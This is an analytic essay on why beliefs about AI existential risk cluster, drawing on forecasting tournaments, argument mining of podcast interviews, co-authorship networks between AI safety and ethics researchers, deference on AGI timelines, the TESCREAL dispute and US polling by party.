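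Rosenberg and colleagues think participants more likely give this answer because they expect new evidence, although naming people whose opinions they would follow looks like direct evidence for social alignment. If trusted colleagues change their minds by 2030, they have probably seen new evidence that the participant expects to find convincing too, so their opinion serves as a proxy for facts that nobody has yet.

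That does not explain why each camp expects only its own authorities to respond well to the facts. Participants seem to judge a person's reasoning partly by whether it has led to the right conclusions so far. Weatherall and O'Connor's simulated researchers followed a similar rule, which caused their beliefs about unrelated problems to line up. The rule can be sensible and still make a person's bundle of beliefs depend on whom they trust. Researchers could separate the two readings by giving participants the new evidence itself and checking whether a trusted colleague's opinion still changes their estimate. The effects are also modest, since even the alignment researchers' answer would remove only 2.4 per cent of the median concerned participant's uncertainty.

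### What eight weeks of contact did not change

Eight weeks in the project did not bring the two camps much closer, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the other side's case was not the main reason they disagreed about AI risk. When Rosenberg and colleagues afterwards asked participants for the best three arguments on each side, both camps could mostly reproduce their opponents' arguments. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many separate failures and that killing everyone would be hard. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought alignment was difficult, progress was fast and commercial pressure was dangerous.

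A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its opening point, that many things had to go right for humanity to survive. Each side understood the other well, though perhaps incompletely, and some participants on both sides felt misunderstood.

The result also resembles that of the earlier tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments over four months of discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

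The lack of convergence is evidence against the idea that isolation alone keeps the camps apart. If people moved towards the views of whoever they talked to, the participants should have moved closer together than they did. But the result fits versions of social alignment in which people discount those they disagree with, and eight weeks of calls with strangers may have less influence than continuing ties to colleagues and friends. It also fits within-mind linkage, because people with coherent beliefs resist changing one of them, and people with different background assumptions can draw different conclusions from the same arguments.

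Hardly anyone in the study changed their mind, so it cannot show much about which beliefs move together. The concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their p(doom), but three then lowered it substantially because policymakers had started paying attention. Their conditional forecasts may therefore miss links that operate in practice, or the three may have responded to a general improvement in mood. The participants' estimates were also unstable. On the question of whether AI would cause two deadly incidents, the second worse than the first, the median concerned participant's conditional p(doom) was 37 per cent in the quick forecast and 17 per cent in the longer one.

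In that longer forecast, the links also varied widely within a camp. One concerned participant put p(doom) at 90 per cent if the incidents happened, and another put it at 6 per cent. Some took dangerous results from evaluators as a sign that superintelligence was near, while others were reassured that evaluators would catch the problem in time. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that they were measuring many sets of views instead of two. When people support the same conclusion with opposite inferences, it is hard to explain their agreement by one argument that persuaded everybody, though they could also have reached high estimates separately by different routes.

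### Disagreement about AI's own goals

The study's survey of long-term outcomes is better evidence for linkage. It covered several ways AI might go badly by 2100, only some of which depend on AI having goals that conflict with human survival.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
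| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large drop in human well-being | 2% | 4% |
| Powerful AI exists but few people use it | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The concerned group's estimate is 600 times the sceptics' for deliberate extinction by AI and 300 times for unintended extinction, but only about 17 times for extinction by human misuse. For misuse that makes people miserable without killing everyone, the sceptics gave the higher estimate. If the concerned group were simply gloomier in general, its estimates should have been higher throughout. The gap is widest for the outcomes that depend most on AI pursuing dangerous goals of its own, as we would expect if each person's reasoning links their beliefs about AI risk.

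AI's goals also cannot be the whole explanation, since the camps' estimates still differ seventeenfold for deliberate misuse by people. They disagree about how hard it is to kill everyone and how soon the technology will exist. The 2022 tournament partly tests for the general pessimism Heninger suspected. Its experts gave higher probabilities of extinction than the superforecasters for every risk, including nuclear weapons and disease, but the difference was much larger for AI. So there may be a weak general factor of pessimism along with a stronger disagreement specific to AI.

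Both camps expected that by 2100 there would be powerful AI, which the survey defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive domains. The median sceptic put the probability at 90 per cent and the median concerned participant put it at 88 per cent. Sceptics expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while concerned participants expected this in 2045. Sceptics thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies and governments would adopt AI slowly.

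The two camps disagree less about the next thousand years than about this century. The researchers asked about the chance that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low well-being. Before 2100, the medians were 35 per cent for the concerned and 7.6 per cent for the sceptics. For the century after that, they were 3 and 12 per cent, and for the rest of the thousand years 1 and 20 per cent. The chance of avoiding all these outcomes for a thousand years was 60 per cent for the concerned and 70 per cent for the sceptics. (Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.) Part of the disagreement about p(doom) is therefore about timing, which shows up as a difference of more than a hundredfold when the question ends in 2100.

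### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to assumptions that go beyond AI. Sceptics usually started from the observation that the world changes slowly and humanity has survived a long time. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary, that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, based on an interview with Karger, adds that sceptics see the world as more resilient to catastrophe, and that the two groups disagree about how well humanity can coordinate.

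A participant called Teshi described how these starting points lead to different calculations. Sceptics list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities. The concerned list what would have to go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. Suppose both lists have four items and everyone gives each item 50 per cent. The sceptic's p(doom) is then 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. The concerned person's chance of survival is also about 6 per cent, which makes their p(doom) about 94 per cent. They disagree about no single item and neither has copied anyone's probabilities, so the whole difference comes from which outcome each treats as the default.

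Sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether this is a general difference in how the camps think. One asked whether the concerned camp would accept such arguments on other subjects, or only for a conclusion they were attached to. Another thought the format of the debate was responsible, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it will happen, while someone who expects no break can point to the record.

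Rosenberg and colleagues want to test whether the difference appears in other debates. If it does, a person's habits of reasoning could link their views on AI with one another. But people may learn such habits from a community. Nine of the eleven sceptics had made their names as forecasters, who commonly start from how often similar events have happened. Many of the concerned came from a community that values following an argument to an unusual conclusion. A person who learned a way of reasoning from a community could then reach a whole bundle of beliefs by applying it alone. The bundle would pass the test of linkage, because changing one belief would change others, but it would still differ between communities for social reasons.

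Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology starts from a similar place to the sceptics' view. Its parts support each other mainly through the pace of change. If AI takes decades to alter the economy, institutions have time to respond, and drastic policies look unnecessary. But a slow pace alone does not mean that AI will remain a tool. Some sceptics in the study treated these as separate questions, and considered a future in which AI acts as an agent but human systems or other AIs keep it under control.

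### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Most of the cruxes will not be settled until 2030, but some forecasts from the 2022 tournament have already proved wrong. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account in the You On AI Field Guide, reports that a September 2025 review found that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that occurred.

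The conditional forecasts from 2023 suggest that these errors would have only a tiny direct effect on the sceptics' p(doom). The median sceptic's estimate was 0.12 per cent if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10 per cent if it did not. For the coding milestone, it was 0.12 per cent either way. A sceptic who was surprised by the Olympiad result but kept the same p(doom) would therefore be acting consistently with these forecasts.

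Short-run results still bear indirectly on the risk of catastrophe, because the assumption that change is usually slow supported both the sceptics' forecasts of AI's progress and their low estimates of catastrophe. When that assumption fails on questions that can be checked against events, there is less reason to rely on it for the catastrophe question, which cannot yet be checked. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much accuracy about 2030 should count as evidence about 2100. The review gives the concerned camp little support either, since the tournament's experts also expected slower progress than occurred. Asking the 22 participants for their estimates again would show whether the unexpected progress has changed their minds, and whether those who revised their view of AI's abilities also revised their p(doom).

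### Arguments taken from interviews

Koçak and colleagues studied experts' reasons using existing interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, in which Fridman talks at length with scientists, entrepreneurs and writers. They collected what guests said about the effects of AI in 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026, and used language models to break it into arguments. DeepSeek and Claude analysed the material separately, then GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and produced a final version.

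Each argument consists of a conclusion and the premises that lead to it. The researchers sorted premises into five kinds: claims about present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. Speakers often leave premises out, and the models had to supply at least one for 76 per cent of conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

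On existential risk, the researchers found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except where the same person had voiced both, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82 per cent of these pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other, meaning that one speaker could not hold both. The figure was 37 per cent for AI's effects on jobs and 26 per cent for its effects on human relationships. On those topics, people who sound opposed are often talking about different things.

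The models then looked for the premises each pair disagreed on. They classified a disagreement as a root if it did not depend on another disagreement, and as derivative if settling a root would resolve it. The table compares how often each kind of premise appears in the arguments with how often it is a root of disagreement.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
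| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers therefore disagreed far more often about what AI will do and what will cause what than about the current state of the technology or what is desirable. In the comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy, both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capable AI to arrive gradually, and expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages as spam filters do. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks a mistake with an existential risk leaves no second chance. The models identified three root disagreements: whether AI will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies when a failure may be final. Four further disagreements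 followed from the question of gradual arrival, so that question is a crux for this pair, at least in their stated arguments.

Across all pairs, the models counted 19,499 disagreements, of which 12,761 were roots. That is about 1.7 roots for each pair whose conclusions contradicted each other. If a single crux generated all of a pair's differences, the pair would have only one root. When several independent disagreements all favour the speaker's own side, something besides logic may have lined them up. But people arguing for a conclusion tend to mention the premises that support it, so even someone with mixed views would look one-sided in these data.

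The arguments also vary within each side. The researchers grouped them by causal mechanism and found 38 among the optimists and 32 among the pessimists. The most common pessimistic mechanism, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for people, appears in 14 arguments by 12 speakers. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and in six arguments, speakers claimed that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed rather than evolved. We would expect less variety if the members of a camp all repeated the same script. But the count depends on how finely the models divided the mechanisms, and people who adopt a conclusion from their friends can still each choose their own argument for it.

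Pessimists used slightly more premises than optimists, 5.9 on average compared with 5.5. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt obliged to explain themselves more fully. That fits the Effective Altruism Forum commenter's view that the burden of argument falls on whoever predicts a break with the past.

Koçak and colleagues say the adversarial collaboration agrees with them because it too found disagreements about causes and forecasts instead of moral conflict, but the agreement is only partial. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the camps had different standards for good evidence, which none of the five kinds of premise is designed to capture. When Blake calls an argument too theoretical and Yael accepts it, they may agree on every fact in it. A method that looks for incompatible premises could miss their different standards and attribute the disagreement to the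 forecast at the end.

The method also cannot show whether beliefs are linked by reasoning within each mind or by social influence. It fills in missing premises on the assumption that speakers intend their arguments to be coherent, so it will tend to find a connected argument whether or not the connections produced the belief. Holyoak and Simon's students gave opposite, well-connected accounts of the same case within an hour, which shows how quickly such arguments can form around a conclusion. Koçak and colleagues state that they make no claim about why speakers argue as they do.

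Their data could still help test whether people's other beliefs change when one does. Some guests appeared in more than one episode, and the interviews cover eight years of rapid progress in AI. Researchers could look for guests who changed their forecast of how gradually AI will arrive, and check whether their views on control and catastrophe had also changed by the next interview.

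## Co-authorship, deference and shared institutions in the AI risk communities

The reasons people give in interviews don't show whom they learned those reasons from. Records of who writes papers together, who funds whom and whose forecasts people repeat come closer to the fourth test, whether positions follow personal ties.

The largest such record comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, for which Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that were mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. They counted a tie between any two authors who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1 per cent of ties linked authors in the same community, and that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the communities.

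### Communities defined by keywords

Roytburg and Miller used 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", to classify papers. Papers that match only safety keywords count as pure safety, those that match only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labeled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers together. The author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, about a fifth of the total.

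These labels are based on what people write about, so someone who studies prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a language model) counts as a safety researcher even if they think talk of extinction is nonsense. A single stray keyword from the other list, in any of their papers, is enough to label an author as mixed. As a result, 51 per cent of the authors in the network are mixed, compared with only 9.5 per cent of papers.

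Under these definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because that paper's keywords would count towards both authors' labels. Yet 16.9 per cent of the ties in the study run between the communities. The published percentages (83.1 overall, 73.5 for safety authors and 68.2 for ethics authors) fit together exactly if every author belongs to one of two groups. So Roytburg and Miller probably assigned mixed authors to the side they leaned towards, although they do not state a rule.

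Shared papers also inflate the 83.1 per cent. If two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, half of each person's record is the same, so their labels will tend to match even if they met by accident. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they shuffled the labels or rewired the ties, but neither comparison removes this effect, because both break the connection between an author's label and the papers that produced it.

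Their network of papers avoids the problem because each paper gets its label from its own keywords. Two papers are linked if they share an author, and 71.2 per cent of the links join papers of the same kind. We calculate from the published percentages that about 52 per cent would do so if authors ignored the division between safety and ethics. The equivalent baseline for the 83.1 per cent is 51 per cent. Authors therefore tend to stay with their subject, but more than half of the links involving a safety paper connect it to an ethics paper.

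The claim about the 5 per cent is much weaker. Roytburg and Miller's detailed results are for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors, about 228 people, lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. When the researchers assigned the safety and ethics labels at random in the same network, the figure was 86.4 per cent, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect everybody, whatever they work on.

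The co-authorship network shows some separation between the safety and ethics communities. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels were random. But the figure is 23.6 per cent for two safety authors and 15.0 per cent for two ethics authors, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. This looks like a close-knit safety community beside a looser ethics one. If people picked up their bundles of beliefs from co-authors, beliefs should correlate more strongly among safety researchers, which a survey of both communities could check.

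The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts. Many safety researchers publish mainly through these, partly because peer review takes months, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. The study's conference data may therefore miss the places where safety researchers influence one another most.

AI safety and AI ethics papers may be growing more alike even though their authors seldom work together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to compare the meaning of titles and abstracts, and found that the two groups of papers have become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. Both fields now study faulty benchmarks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions).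 Topics can evidently reach people who have no co-authors in the other field, so co-authorship is a poor guide to who influences whom.

### Why colleagues agree

Even complete data on colleagues' ties and beliefs would not be enough to explain why they agree. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010), Shalizi and Thomas illustrate the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey might have inspired Ian to jump. They might have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because both like roller coasters and are thrill-seekers by nature. The bridge might also be collapsing under them. Holding Joey back would tend to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences Ian.

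It is hardest to tell whether friends have influenced each other when they share a trait that nobody has recorded. Suppose half the people in a field are inclined to take speculative arguments seriously, and 80 per cent of them have a high p(doom), compared with 20 per cent of the others. Suppose also that friends share the trait 90 per cent of the time and never influence each other. Someone whose friend has a high p(doom) then has a 64 per cent chance of having one too, compared with 36 per cent for someone whose friend has a low one.

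Following people over time isn't enough to separate influence from hidden similarity. Your friend's opinion last year is a clue to your friend's temperament, which is a clue to yours, so it helps to predict your opinion this year even after allowing for your own opinion last year. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observations alone cannot separate the two. Researchers also need either strong assumptions about how the process works or data on the traits that lead people to form ties or to act as they do.

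They also describe the reverse mistake. If people choose similar friends and then copy them, as in the account of liberals and lattes, a lasting trait can come to predict a choice without causing it.

Temperament is a plausible hidden trait behind beliefs about AI risk. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 alignment researchers who answered a questionnaire from the company AE Studio scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, and on openness. A person who worries easily may be more likely both to join the field and to expect the worst from AI. A comparison with other AI researchers would be more useful, since people in technical jobs may differ from the public in the same way.

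Shalizi and Thomas mention a partial remedy, which is to find someone who is as similar to a person as their friend is but could not have influenced them. For AI, a researcher could compare how much employees agree with current colleagues and with people who left the same employer before those employees arrived. If they agree no more with their current colleagues, contact has probably added little to the agreement.

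### Entering the field

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors study how the AI safety community recruits and keeps its members. They describe an imaginary student whose path, they say, approximates a real one. The student joins a campus group, reads books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about the future of AI, and decides on a career in reducing its risks. The student then builds language models at a technology company and spends free time reading safety papers from the same forums. Ahmed and co-authors call this an epistemic community, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They argue that forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions hold the community together.

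People on this path encounter the arguments and make friends at the same time, as the safety researchers in Field's survey probably did, since most of them had taken part in the same fellowship. The study describes one community in depth, so it cannot show what happens to students who read the same books alone.

People who stay then work among the same few institutions. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) Staff move between training programmes, research organisations and the companies, and many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends and partners among their colleagues. Alex Altair, who recently chose members for a small research team, said it was much easier to take people he already knew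 than strangers, whom he had to vet. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 outsiders with an average of 15 years' professional experience called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made.

The conditions for social alignment therefore exist, but people who already agreed would build much the same institutions, since a funder who expects catastrophe will pay people who want to prevent it. Funding can also change what people work on without changing what they think. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model's internal parts produce its answers) to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Even if he is right, researchers who took up the subject for the money may not have changed their p(doom).

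Researchers could use competitive admission to separate selection from influence. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, has seen applications rise about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer puts its admission rate close to Harvard's. Applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed should have similar temperaments and prior beliefs, so if their beliefs differed a year later, the programme would be the likely cause. The comparison would be most informative on questions that no mentor teaches and that have little bearing on one another, because a difference there would be hard to attribute to better arguments.

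### Whom people follow on timelines

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quote a date for AGI had worked it out themselves. If so, people might be revising their views in response to each other's as if these had been reached independently, when all their information came from perhaps ten people.

The same month, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named the people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who had written a long forecasting report, and each was at least twice as common as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. Some of these people rely on similar assumptions, so respondents who named different people may not have been drawing on independent judgements.

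The respondents were volunteers, and these communities admire people who form their own view, so some may have overstated their independence. People also find it hard to notice their own deference. One forum user wrote that even their own view on timelines was strongly influenced by knowing that Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo had said five to seven years. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with experts, tried to avoid this problem by asking them to answer from their own model of the world and not to defer to others.

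Even sensible deference changes what a headcount is worth. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity and each estimate has an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a variance of σ²/*n*. If the errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If *n* people's estimates have equal variance and a correlation of *r* between each pair, their average has the same variance as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. We can call this the effective number of people. For 50 people and a correlation of 0.3, it is 50 / 15.7, or about three.

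| Average correlation between errors | 10 people count as | 50 people count as | 500 people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, however many people join. The same measure applies to Clarke's guess. If 50 people divide evenly among ten independent authorities and copy them exactly, the effective number is ten. If the authorities have read one another and their errors correlate at 0.3, the effective number is 2.7, both for the ten authorities and for their 50 followers.

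Nobody knows *r* for p(doom), because measuring the correlation between people's errors requires knowing the right answer. Errors can also correlate without any deference, when everyone relies on the same misleading evidence. The discount applies to sceptics too, since many of them share a background in machine learning or a habit of forecasting from how often similar things have happened.

Deference can also create a bundle by accident. Suppose 500 people are split equally among ten authorities, and each adopts their authority's views on timelines and on some unrelated question. With only ten authorities, the two sets of views will often correlate by chance at 0.33 or more in either direction, because the standard deviation of such a correlation is 0.33. The 500 followers will show exactly the same correlation. If a researcher treated them as 500 independent people, a correlation of 0.33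 would be more than seven standard errors from zero, and it would appear again in every new sample from the same community. The forum survey covered only timelines, so it can't show whether people follow the same authority on several questions.

### What alignment researchers think their colleagues believe

People can only conform to what they think others believe, and they may be wrong. Berg and colleagues asked the alignment researchers in the AE Studio survey to rate statements, first for themselves and then as they thought the community would.

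Respondents accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues found promising, but they got other predictions wrong. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought the community did. They predicted that colleagues would see work on AI capabilities and alignment as incompatible, when most respondents thought the two were compatible. They also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much the community valued high intelligence over qualities such as a strong work ethic.

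On timelines and capabilities, these researchers kept opinions that they believed to be unusual. This counts against strong conformity, because if they had adopted what they took to be the community's view, their own answers would have matched their predictions. Conformity may be greater in public, though. If the people who expect AGI soonest also write the most, and others keep quiet because they think they are in a minority, newcomers will learn a version of the community's beliefs that most members do not hold.

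Both mistakes also fit a stereotype of the worried researcher, who expects AGI very soon and regards all capabilities research as dangerous. Respondents therefore attributed a tighter bundle of beliefs to their colleagues than the colleagues actually held. Roughly two-thirds of respondents supported pausing or slowing AI development, and many of them must also have believed that capabilities and alignment work are compatible. Bensinger had also expected more agreement than he found in his survey of safety researchers.

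The gap between prediction and reality may partly reflect who answered. Berg and colleagues recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong, and most respondents were under 30. They were predicting the views of the whole community, which may have included many people with shorter timelines who did not respond. That would not easily explain why their predictions about research directions were accurate. Those may be easier to predict because people can see what their colleagues work on but have to guess what those colleagues expect.

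### The dispute over TESCREAL

The philosopher Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, trace a wider set of beliefs to a common social origin. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements or ideas:

- transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance human beings
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space
- singularitarianism, the expectation of superhuman intelligence in the fairly near future
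- rationalism, the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning
- effective altruism, which uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future

The title of Torres and Gebru's paper links eugenics with the promise of utopia through AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an account of what drives the attempt to build AGI. Torres and Gebru write that the seven ideologies overlap and share origins. If they are right, many people hold these ideas together because they inherited them from the same circles, as social alignment predicts.

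Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the term “TESCREAL” refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will become strange very quickly and that AI is among the technologies that matter most. Brennan compares them to American Republicans and Democrats, who disagree but share a commitment to liberal democracy.

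Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Others donate to buy malaria nets while working on pandemics, or accept the arguments about AI but reject the view that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Brennan thinks Torres and longtermists disagree about priorities mostly because they disagree about facts. That would make people's priorities a result of their own reasoning, since anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

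Neither side counts how many people hold which of the seven beliefs, so the dispute rests largely on examples. If Yudkowsky's and Andreessen's camps inherited the same assumptions, that inheritance cannot explain why the first expects catastrophe and the second abundance. It could help explain why the two camps argue with each other in terms that many AI ethics researchers reject. A shared origin also does not show that ideas are logically unrelated, since a small group may develop one idea because it follows from another.

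### Colleagues who reached opposite conclusions

Torres, once a longtermist philosopher, came to think longtermism deeply harmful. According to Brennan, Torres now supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that continued technological development will almost certainly lead to a global catastrophe. Torres rejects most of Yudkowsky's philosophy but supports much the same policy. If only loyalty to a community held together the beliefs of people worried about AI risk, someone who broke with that community so publicly would be unlikely to share its best-known demand.

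Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are the most famous case of colleagues who disagree about AI risk. LeCun worked in Hinton's group in Toronto in the late 1980s, LeCun and Bengio worked together at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, and all three shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio said that recent progress had made them much more worried, and both signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign and has remained dismissive. The three had the same technical background, could see the same language models, and had ties going back decades before the dispute. If there are only two positions, at least two of any three people must agree, so a two-to-one split is the least agreement possible.

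Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson both wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where in 2008 they debated whether AI would improve itself in a sudden leap. Despite years of shared readers and interests, they disagreed, with Hanson expecting gradual change spread across many organisations.

These cases show that close ties do not guarantee agreement, but people remember them because they are surprising. A fairer test would take everyone who had written a paper with a signatory of the 2023 statement before it appeared, and check whether they were more likely to sign than researchers of the same seniority in the same subject. If they were not, ties would matter less than one would expect from the institutions around AI safety. Shalizi and Thomas's objection would still apply to a positive result, because people who choose to write papers together may already have shared whatever later led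 them to sign.

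## Public opinion on AI and political party

Most members of the public have no colleagues in AI research and have come across few of the arguments that link beliefs about AI. Even among the AI researchers in Field's survey, most had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. But most Americans identify with a political party or lean towards one, and people can get opinions from a party without getting reasons for them. Party supporters are therefore a good group in which to look at whether social alignment shapes beliefs about AI.

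### Four classes of concern

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 US adults into four classes by their answers to nine questions in an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey. Six questions asked how concerned people were about specific risks: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. The other three asked whether AI made them more excited or more concerned, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone too far or not far enough. No question mentioned extinction or loss of control, so the classes are weak evidence of people's p(doom).

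| Class | Share of adults | Most common answers on the six risks | Trust in AI for important decisions | Regulation has not gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread out, about half "not too" or "not at all" concerned | 38% trust it | Opinion divided |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" | 46% distrust it | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" | 68% distrust it | 65% |
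| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" | 79% distrust it | 67% |

Rafe and colleagues argue that the classes differ in kind rather than forming a single scale from low to high concern. On the six risks, though, the classes look much like four steps on one scale. Answers about regulation don't fit that scale. Concerned Pragmatists and people in Extreme Alarm gave very different answers about the risks but nearly the same answer about whether the rules go far enough. Across the whole sample, the association between answers on any two of the six risks was between 0.33 and 0.45, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The association between answers on a risk and wanting more regulation was only 0.09 to 0.17.

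Concerns about the six risks may also go together partly because all six questions offered the same five answers, so a person who tends to pick the strongest option would seem extremely concerned about everything. The method, latent class analysis, assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated among people in the same class. This assumption failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. The number of classes is also a judgement. The fit kept improving up to seven classes, the most that the researchers tried, but they rejected five classes because the smallest would have held only 1.5 per cent of the sample.

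The same survey also asked about dangers on the road, which allows something close to Heninger's proposed check of whether pessimism about AI goes with pessimism about other subjects. People in the Extreme Alarm group rated speeding, drunk driving, phone use at the wheel and three other hazards as more serious than the AI Ambivalent did, by 0.16 to 0.26 points on a three-point scale. Rafe and colleagues explain this with the theory that people judge all hazards through one cultural worldview. An anxious temperament, or a habit of choosing strong answers, would produce the same result.

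Concern did not predict whether people thought AI drives better than humans. Moderate Skeptics were the most inclined to favour human drivers. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to distrust of AI, but in their data Moderate Skeptics distrust AI less than the two more worried classes do.

Party made little difference in 2024. Republicans had 1.2 times the odds of Democrats of being in Extreme Alarm rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists, and independents had about twice the odds of being Moderate Skeptics. Ten personal characteristics together, including party, age, gender and race, improved the model's fit by only 2.5 per cent. The researchers also analysed Republicans and Democrats separately and found similar classes in both, with a similarity score of 0.96 out of 1, although the lowest score, 0.79, fell below their threshold. The third of the four tests therefore counts against party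 loyalty as the cause of the public's bundle of everyday worries, because the bundle appears within each party.

### Concern moves from one party to the other

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the overall share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026.

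Overall concern has held steady, but the difference between the parties has changed. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Between 2023 and 2025, Republicans' concern fell by nine points and Democrats' rose by five, closing the gap.

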